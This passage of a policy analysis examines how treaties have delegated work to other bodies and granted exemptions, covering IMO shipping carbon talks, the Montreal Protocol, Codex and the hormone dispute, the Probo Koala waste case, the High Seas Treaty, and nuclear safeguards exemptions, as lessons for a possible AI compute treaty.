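In April 2025, 63 countries voted to approve the IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework and 16 oil-producing states voted against it (Schuler, 2025, *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern as IMO Postpones Global Shipping Carbon Tax*). A vote on formal adoption was due that October. Before that vote, the US government threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported the framework, and delegates from many developing countries complained of bullying. President Trump called it a "Green New Scam Tax" and said the United States would not comply (Ship & Bunker, *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*). American officials argued that the framework's carbon charge could raise shipping costs by more than 10%, according to media reports cited in *Talks on net zero shipping framework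 shelved* (Mishra, 2025).

Singapore then proposed a year's delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. Delegates approved the delay by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The delay needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework would have taken two-thirds of the MARPOL parties present and voting. If everyone who opposed the delay had voted for the framework and everyone who supported the delay had voted against it, the framework would have won about 46% of the vote, or 55% with all 21 abstainers in favour. This is a rough guide, since some governments that wanted more time may have supported the framework, but it suggests that adoption was already out of reach despite the 80% majority in April.

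IMO (2025) announced that its members would use the year to work "towards consensus", although its rules don't require consensus. The members met again in London in spring 2026, when nearly 100 delegations spoke. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reported that they kept the framework under consideration and invited further amendments. A working group with nearly 1,400 registered participants then spent five days in November on the remaining disputes without settling them. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reported that IMO extended the regular committee meeting into 4 December, the day reserved for a possible vote on adoption.

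The meeting on 4 December ended with a second postponement. Most countries, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, still backed the framework's basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that delegates nevertheless approved a weaker text as the likely basis for further talks. The text starts with one limit instead of two and leaves its level undecided. It would also let a shipping company that missed the limit invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, so the company might earn a return on its penalty. The United States wants no mandatory charge and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme.

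Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so adoption in October 2027 would bring them into force in early 2029, with 2030 as the first year of compliance. The 2025 version is still formally under consideration, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reports that its adoption looks increasingly unlikely. Delay matters because a large ship lasts about 25 years, so one that enters service in 2029 could still be burning oil in 2054.

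### Tacit and explicit acceptance

After IMO votes to adopt an amendment, governments still have to accept it before it binds them. For technical rules like these, MARPOL normally uses tacit acceptance, which counts parties as accepting unless they object. They have at least ten months after adoption to do so. The amendment fails only if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. A party can opt out if it acts in time, but its ships would still have to meet the same standards in the ports of countries that apply the rules.

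Under explicit acceptance, silence counts as refusal. MARPOL's parties can choose this method when they adopt an amendment. The amendment then needs written acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, together owning at least half of the world's tonnage. If 30 of 100 parties accepted in writing, 30 objected and 40 did nothing, then, leaving tonnage aside, the amendment would pass under tacit acceptance because fewer than 34 had objected, but fail under explicit acceptance because 37 more would need to accept in writing.

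In October 2025, opponents of the Net-Zero Framework pushed to switch it from tacit to explicit acceptance if the vote went against them, according to Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, an account for readers in the ammonia fuel industry. IMO has indicated that explicit acceptance rarely succeeds. Delegates postponed the vote, which made the question moot. Tacit acceptance solves the problem of governments that are slow to ratify, which would matter a great deal for a compute limit that needs frequent revision, but it doesn't stop governments from preventing adoption in the first place.

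### Would the climate talks have done better?

Some of the same governments opposed strong measures at both IMO and the UN climate talks. Saudi Arabia helped block the shipping charge at IMO. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, Russia and a Saudi-led group of 22 Arab countries were the main opponents of any explicit call to phase out fossil fuels, according to Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. Saudi Arabia and Russia also objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, the think tank CSE said in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

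These governments are stronger in the climate talks because decisions there need consensus, as PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026) points out. The 16 states that voted against the Net-Zero Framework in April 2025 could not stop IMO from approving it, but far fewer could have blocked such a measure in the climate talks. If oil producers were the only obstacle, IMO was the better place to seek a charge on shipping.

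COP31 is an imperfect test, though. It failed partly because countries that wanted stronger action, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Panama and the Marshall Islands, also used the consensus rule, rejecting a text that didn't mention fossil fuels. The parties still adopted several separate decisions, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), so a narrow agreement on ships might conceivably have passed even though the broad declaration failed.

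The United States complicates the comparison further. It was absent from COP31, its second missed summit in a row, but it campaigned hard at IMO. If shipping had stayed in the climate talks, the United States could have made the same threats from outside, even with no delegate in the room to object. Besides tariffs, it threatened sanctions and visa restrictions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), and neither requires a seat at the meeting. A compute treaty would be even more exposed to American opposition, since so much of the world's AI compute and chip design is American. Giving the task to a body that decides by majority would not remove that problem.

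The climate talks also had many chances to take the subject back. UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* lists what the climate convention's technical committee has done about bunker fuels since 1997. From 2008 to 2017 the committee mostly took note of reports from ICAO and IMO and asked for more. At five sessions between December 2018 and December 2023, countries failed to agree on any conclusions. In November 2025 they put the matter off to the next session. This is evidence that the talks would have struggled even if they had kept the subject, but it isn't conclusive, because countries that wanted no action in the talks could say that ICAO and IMO were dealing with it.

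The agencies also inherited a dispute from the climate treaties over whether developed countries should have heavier duties. Under the climate convention they do, because they have emitted more and can afford more. But IMO treats all ships alike, whatever flag they fly, and ICAO's founding treaty forbids discrimination between airlines. Developing countries wanted the agencies to apply the convention's principle, while developed countries wanted global rules. Transport & Environment blamed this disagreement for the deadlock in both agencies before the 2009 Copenhagen summit.

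There is a strong practical case for applying the same rules to all ships, whatever their flag. If a charge applied only to vessels registered in developed countries, an owner could avoid it by re-registering in Panama. Kyoto set emission targets only for developed countries, so a shipping rule on the same model would have had this loophole. IMO's 2011 efficiency standard avoided it by covering new ships under every flag. By leaving shipping to IMO, states got a binding rule at a time when the climate treaty could not impose emission cuts on developing countries. The rule was modest and took 14 years, but it is hard to see how the climate talks would have produced it sooner.

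| Measure | Agreed | Years after Kyoto | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency standard for new ships (IMO) | 2011 | 14 | Binding |
| Fuel reporting by large ships (IMO) | 2016 | 19 | Binding |
| Aircraft CO2 standard (ICAO) | 2016 | 19 | States may opt out by notifying ICAO |
| Offsetting by airlines (ICAO) | 2016 | 19 | Voluntary until 2027 |
| Net-zero goal for shipping (IMO) | 2023 | 26 | None |
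| Net-Zero Framework (IMO) | Approved in 2025 but not adopted | 28 | None yet |

One sentence of the treaty gave both agencies the same instruction, yet IMO produced a binding standard five years before ICAO agreed its own. Being left to another body can't alone explain that difference. Part of the explanation is technical, since ships can slow down or change fuel more easily than aircraft. ICAO also had a stronger mandate to promote its industry's growth, and governments can opt out of its standards.

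Deferral probably did the most harm among governments willing to act. The EU's total emissions have fallen by about 30% since 1990, while those from its international aviation have risen by 29% and those from its international shipping by 26%, according to Bruegel. If these emissions had counted towards its targets, the EU would have had to restrain them or cut more elsewhere. Within aviation, emissions from domestic flights in EU countries fell by 13% between 2000 and 2018, while those from international flights leaving these countries rose by 51%.

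Accounting can't be the whole reason for that contrast. American emissions from domestic flights fell by 9% between 2005 and 2018 while those from departing international flights rose by 34%, even though the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and so had no target under it. Trains can also replace short flights much more easily than long ones.

The EU's later treatment of ships suggests that willing governments could have done more. Since January 2024, its carbon market has covered large ships entering its ports under any flag. It is gradually extending to all emissions from voyages between EU ports and half of those from voyages that start or end outside the EU. The EU did this without waiting for IMO to agree on a global charge. It had a similar law for foreign flights in place in 2012, but suspended it in favour of ICAO's negotiations, which took four more years to produce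 an offset scheme.

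## When has leaving rules to another body worked, and when has it failed?

Kyoto's negotiators gave ICAO and IMO a subject to handle but set no amount, date or fallback. Other treaties have divided the work differently. The ozone treaty relies on expert panels for advice, and this arrangement has the best record. World trade law uses food standards written by another organisation, Codex, which handles routine matters well and contested ones badly. The main treaty on hazardous waste leaves out waste from the normal running of ships, and this exclusion contributed to a disaster in 2006. The newest case is an agreement on marine life in the high seas, which has to fit around older bodies for fishing, shipping and mining. It is too early to judge.

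### Ozone: experts advise and governments decide

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started setting up expert panels for it in 1988, according to *Assessment Panels*, a page from the treaty's secretariat. The original four covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the last two later merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

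TEAP studies which uses of a chemical still lack a substitute, what the substitutes cost and how quickly countries could switch. Many of its experts come from the industries concerned, so they know the equipment well but may have a stake in the panel's findings. The parties have kept the panel's role narrow. An older version of its mandate, in UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, barred it from recommending policy or judging national plans. According to UNEP, the current version allows recommendations only "when specifically requested".

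Governments then decide in one of two ways. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls by adopting an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, this takes a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every party about six months after official notice, without ratification. No party can opt out, which makes it stronger than the tacit acceptance IMO uses. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

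Since 1990, the protocol has also required the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years using the panels' reports, so no government can easily keep the evidence off the agenda.

Funding decisions follow the same pattern. TEAP studies how much the treaty's Multilateral Fund will need over the next three years, and the parties then negotiate the amount, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations. By 2014 the fund had provided over $3 billion to help developing countries comply, according to a UNEP meeting report. A country that misses its targets may receive help or a warning, and may eventually have some of its treaty rights suspended. Parties also restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined the treaty.

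This is only a weak form of deferral, since governments ask the experts factual questions and keep the decisions for themselves. The experts still have real influence, notably when they assess requests to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide. The panels explain only part of the treaty's success. It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell.

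### Moving HFCs from one treaty to another

Some of those substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), caused a problem for the climate treaties. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of CO2. UNEP says HFC emissions are about 2% of greenhouse gas emissions and have grown by more than 10% a year where nobody controls them.

The Kyoto Protocol already covered HFCs, but it counted them together with five other gases, so a country could let its HFC emissions rise and cut CO2 instead. Developing countries, where demand for air conditioning was growing fast, had no targets. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, which already had panels, a fund and a licensing system for the same industry. India and China objected at first that gases harmless to the ozone layer belonged in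 the climate talks. By 2016 India had made its own proposal, as had the EU, the North American countries and a group led by Micronesia, according to IGSD (2016), a Washington institute that supported the change.

The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment that October, seven years after the first proposal. Even the most successful of these cases was slow, since HFC emissions growing at 10% a year would have nearly doubled in that time.

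The amendment limits each country's production and consumption of HFCs against a baseline. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, much like the sum that inspectors would use to track chips. UNEP gives the schedule for three groups of countries:

| Group | Controls start | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
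| Other developing countries, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Saudi Arabia helped block the shipping charge at the IMO but accepted a binding limit on greenhouse gases in another forum, partly because of the later dates and the fund. But a limit on refrigerants also costs an oil exporter much less than a charge on burning oil, so the different outcomes may have little to do with the two institutions.

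The climate treaties' duties apply to greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", so adding HFCs to the Protocol could have accidentally removed them from the climate treaties. A short article in the amendment keeps HFCs under the earlier climate commitments. Developed countries still count HFCs in their climate reports while they phase them down under the Protocol, and their climate duties would remain if the phase-down failed. International flights and shipping have no equivalent safeguard.

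### Codex and the vote on beef hormones

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization. Separate panels of scientists advise it on safety, but its member governments adopt the standards.

Until 1995 governments could adopt or ignore Codex standards. That year the new World Trade Organization (WTO) brought in the SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under the agreement, a national food rule that conforms to the Codex standard is presumed legal under trade law. A government needs a risk assessment to justify a stricter rule, or any rule where Codex has no standard. WTO members therefore didn't have to write any food standards, and the agreement could work even if Codex never finished one.

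Codex held its first session under the new rules in Rome in July 1995. Its report describes much routine work (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1995). Delegates widened the canned crab standard to include more edible parts of the animal, and France recorded its disagreement about the acidity of whey powder.

American farmers gave cattle five growth hormones that the European Community had banned since 1988, including in imported meat. In an earlier vote on four of the hormones, Codex had considered whether farmers needed the new technology as well as whether it was safe, according to Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards*. This approach favoured Europe. Once the SPS Agreement was in force, a Codex limit on hormone residues could help the United States challenge the ban.

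The delegates argued at length over whether to rely only on the available scientific evidence or also consider factors other than health. Spain, speaking for the EU, asked to postpone the matter until after a European conference later that year. The motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and most members agreed. The limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, so the vote would have been tied if two delegations had switched sides.

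The European Community's observer complained that a secret vote contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency. He warned that the Community might rethink its participation, though several EU governments, including the Dutch and Swedish, distanced themselves from that threat.

In 2012 Codex again held a close vote, adopting limits for ractopamine, another growth promoter, by 69 to 67, according to the American delegate's report (USDA, 2012). This time the EU had asked for the secret ballot. The United States, which had won, said votes should be a rare exception to consensus. At another session, after losing a vote by 16 to 46, it had objected that governments needed time to consider how the new guidelines would affect them under WTO law, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Each side's view of the procedure seems to have depended a good deal on whether it expected to win.

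Codex also had no deadline. At the 1995 session, delegates voted 33 to 31 to put off a decision on limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yields. Seventeen years later, Codex still had not adopted the limits.

### The hormone dispute at the WTO

Codex standards didn't bind anyone directly, as a British agriculture minister told Parliament in October 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The European Parliament asked in January 1996 for the total ban to continue, and a new directive kept it in place (EUR-Lex). The United States took the ban to the WTO the same year.

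In August 1997, a WTO panel ruled for the United States in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997). According to Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, Europe had to adopt the international standards or produce definitive evidence of an identifiable risk. Earthjustice is an environmental law group and disliked the result, but its complaint is serious, because European law was now being tested against a standard that had passed by four votes in an organisation whose decisions were voluntary.

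The WTO's appeals body softened the ruling in 1998. It held that governments have a right to seek more protection than Codex offers, and that the complaining country must first make a case against them. Europe still lost because it hadn't based its ban on an adequate assessment of the risks, and it also lost over a sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard. The vote in Rome therefore mattered less to the final result than its fame suggests, although it had made the American case easier to bring.

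Europe kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against about $117 million of European trade a year, and the two sides reached a truce only in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle. All the sanctions came from the WTO system because Codex has none of its own. Codex also didn't get much more money for its new responsibilities. Delegates in Rome learned that its next budget would be the same as the previous one.

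Codex's scientists could estimate how much hormone residue was safe to eat, but whether consumers should be able to refuse hormone-treated beef even at a safe level was a political question. WTO members left that question unresolved when they gave Codex standards legal weight, so it came up in the vote on residue limits.

### Ship waste and the Probo Koala

Under the 1989 Basel Convention, an exporter may send hazardous waste abroad only if the importing country has agreed in writing. The treaty leaves some waste to other international rules. According to the text on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, Article 1 excludes radioactive waste that comes under other international controls. It also excludes waste from "the normal operations of a ship" if another international instrument covers its discharge.

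The main instrument is IMO's MARPOL treaty. It limits what ships may release into the sea and requires ports to provide facilities for receiving their waste, but it doesn't require one country to get another's consent. This makes sense for ordinary ship waste, because a ship that arrives with oily water in its hull needs somewhere to pump it out and can't wait for two governments to agree.

In 2006 the commodity trader Trafigura had low-grade gasoline washed with caustic soda aboard a chartered tanker, the Probo Koala. This produced a foul-smelling, toxic waste. The ship began to unload it in Amsterdam, but the disposal company examined the waste and sharply raised its price. The authorities then let the ship take the waste back and leave. Trafigura and the captain had described it as ordinary MARPOL waste, and Dutch officials later said this had misled them.

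The ship unloaded the waste in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, on 19 and 20 August, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. Officials estimated that 15 people died and more than 100,000 sought medical help. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness.

Which treaty applied depended on whether washing gasoline counts as a normal operation of a ship. *Notice #1* (2006), published by the French environmental group Robin des Bois three weeks after the dumping, concluded that Basel didn't apply because it excludes waste from ships. If so, Basel required no consent from Ivory Coast. The opposite argument is that washing gasoline is refinery work wherever it takes place, so the waste should have needed the same consent as waste from a refinery on land. In 2010, four years after the dumping, a Dutch court convicted Trafigura of illegally exporting the waste and concealing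 its nature, and fined it €1 million. The export conviction rested on the EU law that implements Basel, so the second argument did better in court.

The exclusion did not specify who would classify doubtful waste before it moved. In practice, the people who wanted to get rid of the waste described it first, and port officials had to accept or challenge that description while the ship waited. The gap between the treaties gave the trader a plausible label for the waste, but it was only one of the causes, because better officials might have stopped the Probo Koala under the existing rules.

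According to the secretariat of the Basel Convention, the parties began working specifically on ship waste after the Probo Koala case. They asked for closer cooperation with IMO and for a study of possible gaps between Basel and MARPOL. In a master's thesis in French, Denoiseux finds that the case exposed such gaps and credits it with at least starting the cooperation. IMO's members later banned production processes on ships during sea voyages, starting in 2014.

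The exclusion remains and still causes argument. According to Hill Dickinson's *Ship waste, marine casualties and regulatory requirements*, lawyers had to consider it after a ship caught fire in July 2012, since debris from a fire isn't obviously a product of normal operations either. The EU's Court of Justice quoted the clause in a 2025 case, published by BAILII. The Kigali negotiators faced a similar boundary between two treaties and avoided this kind of dispute by letting both apply.

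### What "not undermine" means on the high seas

About two thirds of the ocean lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. Regional fisheries organisations set catch quotas there, IMO regulates ships, and the International Seabed Authority regulates mining. The high-seas biodiversity agreement of 2023 adds general rules for protecting marine life, including rules on protected areas and environmental impact assessments. It took effect on 17 January 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). It had 100 parties by 23 September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

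The BBNJ Agreement must "not undermine" existing bodies. According to the text in Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), Article 22 gives the agreement's members three main powers over protected areas. They can create an area, adopt measures compatible with those of existing bodies, and recommend that another body adopt a measure that falls within that body's powers.

Suppose the parties to the High Seas Treaty wanted a protected area in the Sargasso Sea, one of the candidates listed in The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*. They could draw the boundary and set the aims, but they might need three other organisations to act to keep out fishing boats, divert cargo ships and prevent mining. How far the parties could go without those organisations depends on what "not undermine" means in the treaty.

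On a narrow reading, the existing bodies keep exclusive control of their subjects. Chile seems to lean this way. It declared that the agreement shall "in no case undermine" those bodies and called for a "non-prescriptive approach", according to i-law, a legal database. The wording gives this reading some support, because the clause protects the bodies themselves and requires the parties to respect their competences, whereas Articles 22 and 23 refer to undermining the "effectiveness" of measures. Under this reading, a fishing ban could be unlawful even if it saved more fish than the fisheries organisation's own rules.

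A broader reading forbids only decisions that weaken what the existing bodies do. A stricter fishing rule would then be allowed if ships could obey both it and the older one. Article 22 supports this reading too, because the power to adopt compatible measures would be of little use if existing bodies had exclusive control. It also provides that the parties "may" make recommendations, but does not limit them to that. The narrow reading seems stronger for a direct limit on catches, which fisheries organisations plainly have the power to set, and weaker for activities that existing bodies barely regulate.

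DOSI's *BBNJ Policy Recommendations*, from a network of deep-ocean specialists, emphasises that parties to the BBNJ agreement must both avoid undermining other bodies and promote the agreement's aims when they sit in those bodies. DOSI warns that without cooperation, governments might take an issue to whichever organisation has the weakest rules.

The clause also leaves unclear which organisations it protects. *Not 'undermining' who?*, an article written during the negotiations, tried to identify them. The United Nations' *Arrangements to enhance cooperation with relevant legal instruments and frameworks* (2025) confirms that the final agreement doesn't indicate which bodies are "relevant". Under the narrow reading, a body with authority over an activity could block a measure by doing nothing, as long as it counted as relevant. States had a similar problem with ICAO, except that Kyoto left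 them legally free to act on their own.

The agreement has some protection against delay. Decisions on protected areas normally need consensus, but the parties can vote if they can't reach it. If 100 countries voted, 67 would first have to agree that consensus was impossible, and 75 would then have to support the measure. A country can object within 120 days, but only on certain grounds, and where practicable it has to take equivalent measures. The objection lapses after three years unless the country renews it.

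In an emergency that threatens serious harm, the parties can adopt measures lasting up to two years if the responsible body can't deal with the problem in time. This comes close to a backstop clause, though outside emergencies the other bodies face no deadline. If states later create a new organisation for some activity, protected areas that overlap with its work remain in force until the parties have reviewed them.

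### The first year

Governments haven't yet had to choose between the two readings, because the agreement has produced no protected areas. Its first conference is due in January 2027, but The Independent expected no approvals before the second, because the scientific body that must review proposals didn't exist yet. The Ritz Herald's *High Seas Treaty Talks End With Progress* reported that the last preparatory meeting ended in April 2026 with delays in setting up advisory bodies and a dispute over observers. Under the compromise on that dispute, states can object to an observer's attendance, which might keep out campaigners and scientists who would notice when an existing body was failing to act.

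Some of the older bodies have begun to prepare. For example, the advisers of ACAP, a treaty organisation for albatrosses and petrels, have received a paper explaining how the High Seas Treaty affects the organisation. But funding mechanisms were still being developed in May, according to National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026), and The Independent reported in January that governments had not decided how to police protected areas.

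Gaps in membership may cause the most trouble. The agreement leaves mining to the Seabed Authority, but the United States doesn't belong to the Authority and has signed the agreement without ratifying it. Four days after the agreement took effect, a US agency finalised a rule to speed up permits for companies that want to mine the seabed beyond American jurisdiction. Article 25 requires parties to the agreement to cooperate in conservation even if they haven't joined a relevant body, but it can't bind a state that has joined neither the agreement nor the Authority.

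### Comparing the cases

The table treats the two ozone arrangements separately.

| Arrangement | Who had the final decision | Deadline | Who sat in the receiving body | Funds and sanctions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the ozone panels | The treaty's parties | Reassessment at least every four years | Experts, many from industry | Large fund; trade limits and possible loss of treaty rights | Near-complete phase-out of the main ozone-destroying chemicals |
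| HFCs added to the ozone treaty | The ozone treaty's parties, with climate duties still in force | Cuts on fixed dates up to 2047 | Governments | The same fund and sanctions | Binding limits after seven years of talks |
| Food standards left to Codex | Codex members on standards, the WTO on disputes | None | Governments, with advice from scientists | Small budget; sanctions only through the WTO | Routine standards agreed; a long conflict over hormones |
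| Ship waste left to MARPOL | Port authorities, then national courts | None | Governments, at IMO | No large fund; national penalties | An avoidable dispute over which treaty applied |
| High-seas activities left to existing bodies | Disputed | None, outside emergencies | Governments in fisheries, shipping and mining bodies | Not settled | No protected areas yet |

Four cases are too few to show that deferral works because governments keep the final decision, set dates and provide money. The ozone treaty had all three, but it also had cheap substitutes and a small industry. The cases weren't a random sample either. Scholars write about the Probo Koala because things went wrong, and they rarely write about oily water that a port accepted without incident. Smooth arrangements between treaties may therefore be much more common than they are in this table.

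Comparisons within one organisation are a little more reliable, because the rules and most of the members stay the same. Codex agreed on canned crab but not on hormones in the same week, which suggests that the subject mattered at least as much as the institution. A compute limit would be more like the hormone case. It would also lack the ozone treaty's main advantage, because CFC makers had another product to sell, while a developer that had to stop training at 10^24 FLOP might have nothing comparable.

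## What have exemptions done to other treaties?

The Basel Convention left out ship waste because another treaty was supposed to deal with it. Many exemptions don't leave the activity to another body. Governments grant them because the activity is military, the amounts are small, or they see no good substitute. Exemptions shrank most when a government had to justify them again every year. Treaty exemptions with no end date have mostly lasted, including one that nobody used for half a century and that three countries now want to use for submarine fuel.

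### Military fuel in the climate treaties

The Kyoto Protocol's military exemption was narrower than the blanket one campaigners often describe. In 1997 the parties decided that countries would leave emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" out of their national totals and report them separately.

A country therefore reports its air force's emissions in different places depending on the flight. Emissions from a training flight at home belong in the national total. Those from a flight to an overseas base can fall under international transport, and those from a UN-authorised operation have their own heading. Of the three, only the training flight's emissions would have counted against a Kyoto target.

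The exemption has no maximum and no end date. Nearly thirty years later, the reporting tables under the Paris Agreement still list multilateral operations outside national totals. Governments can also merge military figures with others to protect confidential information, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the exemption covers. In 2022 Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that armed forces and their suppliers cause about 5.5% of global greenhouse gas emissions, within a range of 3.3% to 7%. Much of that isn't exempt, and the range is wide because governments report so little.

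### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The drafters of the nuclear rules built their military exemption more carefully. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the inspections and accounts by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's model agreement applies them to material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Powering a warship isn't a peaceful activity, but a reactor isn't a weapon either, so the treaty doesn't forbid it. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement, which usually becomes Article 14 of a country's own agreement, sets out how such fuel can leave safeguards:

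1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it won't use the material in a nuclear weapon and that it isn't breaking a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
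4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA cannot use this procedure to approve or reject the military activity, or to demand secrets about it. The state has to declare how much material it takes out, but there is no limit on the amount.

For decades this exemption had no practical effect. Canada announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 but dropped them two years later. Then, in 2021, Australia agreed to acquire such submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS pact. Brazil has a programme of its own, and in late 2025 South Korea became the third country without nuclear weapons to seek nuclear-powered submarines, according to Rauf (2026) in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*.

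Rauf, a critic of the exemption, expects the three programmes to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade, meaning enriched to 93% or more. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. A thousand kilograms at 93% enrichment contain 930 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 37 times that amount. A submarine reactor of the American or British type can run for some thirty years without new fuel, so inspectors might measure the uranium before it goes in and not see it again for decades.

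In the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the AUKUS governments reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty allows transfers of nuclear material at any enrichment level if they aren't for weapons and respect safeguards. They are probably right about the law. They also have the practical argument that secretly removing fuel would be difficult because Australia would receive its reactors as complete, welded units. That argument applies less well to Brazil, which enriches its own uranium, or to South Korea, which plans to make fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. The Korean fuel would need further enrichment before use in a typical weapon.

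Much depends on terms that negotiators have yet to settle. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) lists what it was discussing with Australia, including what inspectors could check before the fuel left safeguards, how long the exemption would last and when safeguards would return. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, reports that those talks were still going on in June 2026. In it, the AUKUS partners promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material and had no undeclared nuclear activities, but nobody can test that promise until the arrangement exists. Brazil is negotiating "special procedures" under a separate agreement that also involves Argentina, according to the mission's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

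Governments also disagree about who should set the terms. On 18 November 2026, China told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The IAEA plans to send any finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", which could mean a vote or only a discussion. China has a strategic interest in delaying its rivals' submarines, but it also has a point about precedent, because the terms for Australia and Brazil will affect every later applicant, according to InDepthNews.

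No country has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. The article also reports a senior South Korean official saying that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the IAEA talks went badly, which suggests that the pressure to accept strict terms comes from the fuel supplier. A supplier can demand more than paragraph 14 requires, but a country that enriches its own uranium has no such supplier to satisfy.

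### Small quantities of nuclear material

The IAEA created an exemption for small holdings because most countries have no nuclear industry, and full accounts and inspections would burden their governments for little benefit. From 1974 these countries could sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed safeguards as long as they had no nuclear material in a facility and stayed below certain limits, including one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

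The protocol also suspended a country's first report on its nuclear material and the inspections that could check that report. The IAEA therefore could not verify that a country qualified for the exemption, as *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains. The IAEA granted the exemption unless it had information that called the country's eligibility into question, but the exemption kept much of that information from reaching the agency.

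In September 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the protocol was a weakness in the system. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out three changes. Countries would have to make the initial report, inspectors could visit again, and a country with an existing or planned nuclear facility could no longer have a protocol. Countries with small holdings kept much of the relief, including the right to combine their reports into one a year.

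The board could refuse to approve new protocols on the old terms, but it couldn't change those already in force without each country's agreement. The IAEA counted 76 of them in 2005. By the end of 2024, 15 countries still had the old text. The IAEA could draw no safeguards conclusions for those 15, but it drew them for the other 175 countries where it applied safeguards. At the board's June 2026 meeting, the EU was still urging the remaining countries to update or give up their protocols, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*.

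The old text mattered in Saudi Arabia, which signed its protocol in June 2005, three months before the board changed the rules, and later began building a small research reactor while the old terms still restricted inspectors. It gave up the protocol in 2024, the year Bolivia, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone updated theirs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of the 76 states were probably as harmless as they claimed. But an exemption that doesn't require small holders to report what they hold relies on their word, and so would a compute treaty that kept small clusters off its register.

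### Methyl bromide: exemptions by the year

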